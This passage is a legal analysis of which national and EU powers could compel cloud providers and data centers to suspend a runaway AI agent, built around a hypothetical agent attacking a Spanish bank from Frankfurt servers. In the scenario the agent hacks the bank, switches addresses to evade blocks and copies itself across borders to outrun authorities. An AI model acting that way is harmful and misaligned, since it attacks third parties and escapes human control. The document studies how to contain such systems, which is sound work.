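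The operator of the hall neither owns nor runs the servers, so it is probably a bystander. The police can give orders to a bystander only if the danger is immediate and substantial and they can't avert it another way. A bystander can claim compensation from the state, but a responsible party normally can't.

Because the section doesn't list what the police may order, proportionality is the main limit. Suspending the agent's machines is easy to justify. Shutting down the data hall would be lawful only if no lesser measure could work and the danger clearly outweighed the harm to every other tenant.

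### France's statutory powers

Since 2023, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has been able to order internet companies to block or redirect a domain name that is being used in a way that threatens national security. If the domain's owner is an innocent victim, ANSSI normally has to give the owner a chance to fix the problem first. Such an order might cut off an AI agent from copies it controlled through a website, but the copies would keep running.

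A 2013 French law lets state services access an attacking system to neutralise the attack's effects if the attack threatens France's security or its economic or military strength. It also lets the prime minister decide what measures "operators of vital importance" must take in a major cyber crisis. Those measures could include suspending a service, but the list of operators is secret, so outsiders can't tell which cloud companies are on it. Both powers are in the Defence Code, parts of which France's overdue NIS2 law may rewrite.

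Prefects, who represent the government in each department, have a more general power. In an emergency, and if their ordinary means are not enough, they can requisition any property or service and order "any useful measure" until the threat to public order ends. A prefect could probably use this power to make a data center isolate a customer's servers.

### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

France also has a doctrine that lets the government exceed its normal legal powers in exceptional circumstances. Its courts developed the doctrine during the First World War, as heise online's *Without a law* notes. The government relied on it in May 2024 to block TikTok in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific.

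Unrest broke out in New Caledonia on 13 May, with armed confrontations and many casualties. The authorities decided the next day to block TikTok because people were using it to facilitate the violence, according to *Conseil d’État rejects application for TikTok ban in New Caledonia to be suspended* (Blocman, 2024). President Macron declared a state of emergency on 15 May.

The Conseil d'État (2024), France's highest administrative court, recorded that the prime minister had asked the public body that ran the territory's only mobile network to cut access to TikTok. France's 1955 emergency law allows the interior minister to interrupt online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but nobody argued that TikTok was doing so. No specific statute therefore authorized the block.

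Civil liberties groups and individuals asked for an urgent suspension of the block. On 23 May, a judge refused because they had not shown that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. The government lifted the block about two weeks after imposing it.

In its full ruling on 1 April 2025, the Conseil d'État (2025) annulled the decision in a case brought by the Ligue des droits de l'homme, La Quadrature du Net and others, but it did not reject the power itself. According to the Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*, an interruption can be lawful only if it is essential for dealing with particularly serious events and no technical alternative that interferes less with people's rights is immediately available. It may last only as long as the government needs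 to find such an alternative and put it in place.

The TikTok block was unlawful because it was total and had no end date. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the block's duration depended only on whether the disorder continued, not on whether milder measures were impossible.

For a data center, the case shows that a French prime minister can act within a day and without a statute, and that the courts may not rule on the merits until long after the order has ended. The three conditions would also fit an order to suspend an agent for 72 hours while engineers look for a safer way to contain it.

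The New Caledonia precedent has two serious limits. First, the order went to a network operator, which cut off users in the territory while TikTok's servers kept running, so no court has decided whether the doctrine could force a host to suspend a service. Second, EU law does not fully apply in New Caledonia. A similar order in Paris would also have to satisfy the EU's rules on services and fundamental rights.

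### The Nexperia order in the Netherlands

Under the Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952, any minister can give orders to the owner of goods if the minister considers this necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies. Parliamentary questions quote this rule from Article 2 of the act (Tweede Kamer (2025)).

Economic affairs minister Vincent Karremans was the first minister to use the act, applying it to the chipmaker Nexperia on 30 September 2025. The company could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans told parliament that he had kept the order confidential until third parties revealed it on 12 October (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

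Karremans cited serious failings in how Nexperia was run and feared that the chief executive's actions would soon move its European chip production abroad. Regular production could continue under the order, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after talks with China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step after the Chinese authorities had acted to restore chip supplies.

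The case shows that an old emergency law can quickly bind a technology company. One minister signed the order without court involvement or a declared emergency. Members of parliament later asked which emergency he had relied on.

But the minister designed the order to keep production where it was without affecting normal production or exports, so it was close to the opposite of a stop order. He might be able to use the act to stop a data-center company from moving its servers out of the country, but it would be very hard to argue that switching servers off keeps them available. Another obstacle is that the act covers goods, and cloud computing is a service.

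The order did not interfere with production, but the dispute with China that followed left carmakers short of chips within weeks. A shutdown order could likewise cause serious disruption if another government reacts to it.

### Other Dutch powers

Dutch criminal procedure is a better route. Under Article 125p of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a prosecutor who suspects a serious crime can order a communication service provider to make specific data inaccessible, if this is necessary to end the crime or prevent new ones. An investigating judge must authorise the order. A cloud provider could comply by locking the agent's files and freezing its machines. The provider might object that the article covers data and not running programs, but a program is also data.

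A mayor has broader but less suitable powers. Under Article 175 of the Municipalities Act, a mayor can give any order they consider necessary to maintain public order or limit danger during a disaster or serious disturbance, or when there is serious fear of one. In theory, such an order could close a data center. But the power is meant for local emergencies, and the mayor of Amsterdam would struggle to justify using it in response to an attack on a bank in Spain.

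### What Ireland can do now

Ireland still has no NIS2 law, and the draft scheme for one has few provisions that would stop a workload. Authorities that issue operating licences could suspend them, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Draft bill to implement EU cyber measures*, but cloud providers don't need such a licence.

The "emergency powers" proposed for Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would let the agency monitor internet traffic during a "pressing national security threat", according to the Irish Examiner's *National Cyber Security Centre to get new 'emergency powers'*. Monitoring might help find an agent, but the powers are less promising than their name suggests.

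CADE's *Irish cyber security bill faces scrutiny over broad surveillance powers* reports that two civil liberties groups, DRI and ICCL, say the draft bill's scanning, blocking and data-collection powers go beyond NIS2 and lack adequate safeguards. *Recent observations on the National Cyber Security Bill 2024* (2025), by the Irish law firm Philip Lee, also finds that several parts of the bill go far beyond the directive. The blocking powers could matter for a runaway agent, depending on what the final bill lets the NCSC block.

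Until the bill passes, the best way to get a service suspended is probably to seek an injunction from the High Court. The Irish police can get a warrant to search computers and seize evidence, but the warrant does not require anyone to suspend a service. A judge can grant an injunction within hours, initially without hearing the other side. The Spanish bank could ask for one if it had an arguable claim against the provider. The attorney general can also seek injunctions to protect the public from serious breaches of the law. Article 6(4) of the Digital Services Act leaves national courts free to order a hosting provider to end an infringement.

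Directors who ignored an injunction could go to prison for contempt of court, which is a stronger threat than a fine. The injunction would also bind the Dublin company, so the judge could require it to suspend the agent's account wherever the machines were. But someone would have to apply for the injunction and provide evidence, and the order would have to be precise. A public authority that can act on its own initiative doesn't have to wait for someone to go to court.

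### What EU law demands of a national order

A national order that affects a provider in another member state restricts the freedom to provide services under Article 56 TFEU. For an online service like the Dublin provider's, the order must also fall within the exception in the E-Commerce Directive. Public security can justify the restriction under both laws.

In Omega (C-36/02, 2004), the Court of Justice accepted a German police order that stopped a service. The city of Bonn had used a general police clause much like Hesse's to ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill people. The operator used equipment and a game concept from a British company. The Court upheld the ban because it protected human dignity and went no further than necessary. The Court requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and an AI agent breaking into banks would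 be a stronger case of such a threat than the laser game was.

To be **proportionate**, an order must be able to stop the danger, and there must be no milder measure that would work equally well. For the agent, a judge would first consider the traffic block, then suspending the machines, and only then anything larger. If the agent had already evaded a block by switching addresses, a second block would not be an effective alternative.

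A state that restricts free movement must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Pfleger, C-390/12, 2014). Article 16 of the Charter protects a provider's freedom to conduct a business, but the Court allows public authorities to limit that freedom in many ways in the public interest (Sky Österreich, C-283/11, 2013). A provider ordered to suspend service to one customer for three days would have a weak case. If an order stopped service to everyone in a cloud region, the other customers could complain too.

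The most useful precedent on protecting those customers is UPC Telekabel (C-314/12, 2014), about an Austrian injunction that required an internet provider to block a film piracy site. The Court accepted that the provider could choose how to block the site, but the measures had to be strictly targeted and could not needlessly deprive users of lawful content. By analogy, a German official could order the Dublin provider to stop the agent and leave the method to its engineers. Such an order would suit an authority that knew what the agent was doing but not which machines it was using.

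Germany's police statutes clearly provide the legal basis that the Charter requires for limiting a right. France's exceptional-circumstances doctrine might not, because it comes from case law and is vague about what the government may do. La Quadrature du Net made a similar argument under the European Convention on Human Rights, without success. France could reply that settled case law can also count as law. A prefect's written order under a statute would avoid the question.

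Article 47 of the Charter gives the provider a right to challenge the order in court, though it may have to comply first. The authority must therefore give reasons that a judge can check. The remedy must also come in time to be useful. A German court can suspend a police order within a day if necessary, whereas the TikTok applicants waited more than ten months for a ruling on the merits.

### Articles 346 and 347 TFEU

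In addition to the general reservation for national security, two treaty articles let a state depart from the normal rules for security reasons. In Johnston (222/84, 1986), the Court of Justice said such exceptions cover exceptional and clearly defined cases, so a state can't use them as a general opt-out.

The first part of Article 346 allows a state to withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. Germany could use this to avoid telling the Commission how its intelligence service had found the agent. The second part covers measures connected with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material". A commercial cloud region is none of these, even if the army rents some of it.

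Article 347 is broader and concerns measures a state may have to take in a war, under a serious threat of war, or during "serious internal disturbances affecting the maintenance of law and order". The member states must consult each other to limit the damage to the internal market. Germany could plausibly rely on this article to close every cloud region on its territory if hospitals, payments and police communications had all failed and people were looting shops, but probably not if the only victim was a bank.

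Article 347 is risky to rely on because there is almost no case law on it. Under Article 348, the Commission or another member state can take a suspected misuse directly to the Court of Justice, which rules in private. A government would probably invoke Article 347 only after the ordinary public-security exceptions had proved too narrow.

### The Frankfurt case under German law

Suppose the Spanish bank discovers the break-in at 11 pm and traces it to three internet addresses. The Spanish authorities pass the addresses to Germany, where a public database shows they belong to the Dublin provider.

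The police in Hesse are the safest choice to act, because their power doesn't depend on the special conditions that limit the BKA. The new law expressly allows them to ask the BKA for technical help. A crime in progress from servers in Frankfurt is a danger to public security in Hesse, even though the victim is in Spain. Before 2 am, an officer could call the provider's emergency desk, order it to suspend the machines behind the three addresses for 72 hours and preserve a copy, and then confirm the order in writing.

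If the provider complies, the agent stops and the other customers notice nothing.

The main advantage of acting where the hardware is located is that the police can carry out the measure themselves. If the provider refuses or doesn't answer, they can't force open its offices in Dublin, but they can enter the hall in Frankfurt and disconnect the servers. German police law allows this if the responsible party can't or won't act in time.

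However, the police may not know which servers to disconnect. An internet address leads to a virtual machine, and only the provider knows which physical server is running it at that moment. The hall's operator knows which racks the provider rents, but not what is running on them. If the agent uses 50 of the provider's 10,000 servers, police without the provider's help might have to disconnect all 10,000 to be sure of stopping it.

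At that point, the order would close a cloud region rather than suspend a workload, and an attack on one bank would hardly justify that. A better fallback would be to have the network operators block the three addresses while the police kept trying to reach the provider. The agent would keep running but couldn't reach the bank unless it found another route.

The provider could ask an administrative court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The court would probably uphold the narrow order. Germany must notify Ireland and the Commission as soon as possible, and the most likely mistake is failing to do so, because a police officer on a night shift in Frankfurt may not know about the duty.

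### If the agent moves to another country

If the agent copied itself to servers in Amsterdam, the German police couldn't enter the data center there, and the Dutch authorities would have to issue their own order. A Dutch prosecutor would need a suspected crime and a judge's authorisation, which could take hours. If the agent then moved to Paris, a French prefect or the prime minister would have to issue another order. An agent that needed ten minutes to copy itself could always move before the authorities could act.

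An order aimed at the developer's account would be more effective than one aimed at particular servers. If the agent stayed with the same provider, engineers in Dublin could suspend the account in every region at once. EU law doesn't necessarily prevent a national order from applying that widely. In Glawischnig-Piesczek (C-18/18, 2019), the Court of Justice held that the E-Commerce Directive did not stop an Austrian court from ordering Facebook's Irish company to remove a post worldwide, within the limits of international law. But that case concerned a court order about illegal content, and the police in Hesse normally have authority only within their own state. The provider could choose to comply everywhere, but the police could enforce the order only in Hesse.

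An Irish injunction would be stronger, because it would bind the company that controls the account. A well-prepared response might therefore have the police in Hesse stop the machines in Frankfurt on the first night, while the bank or the attorney general asks the High Court in Dublin for an order covering the rest.

Prosecutors can also get information across borders faster than before. Under the EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, they can order a provider in another member state to hand over data, though some orders need a judge's approval. They could use the data to find other accounts the agent had opened. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. An attack on a hospital would qualify for the shorter deadline, but the break-in at the bank probably would not.

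None of this works well if the agent has rented servers from several providers under different names. The police would first have to find out that the accounts belonged to the same agent, and then an authority with power over each provider would have to issue a separate order.
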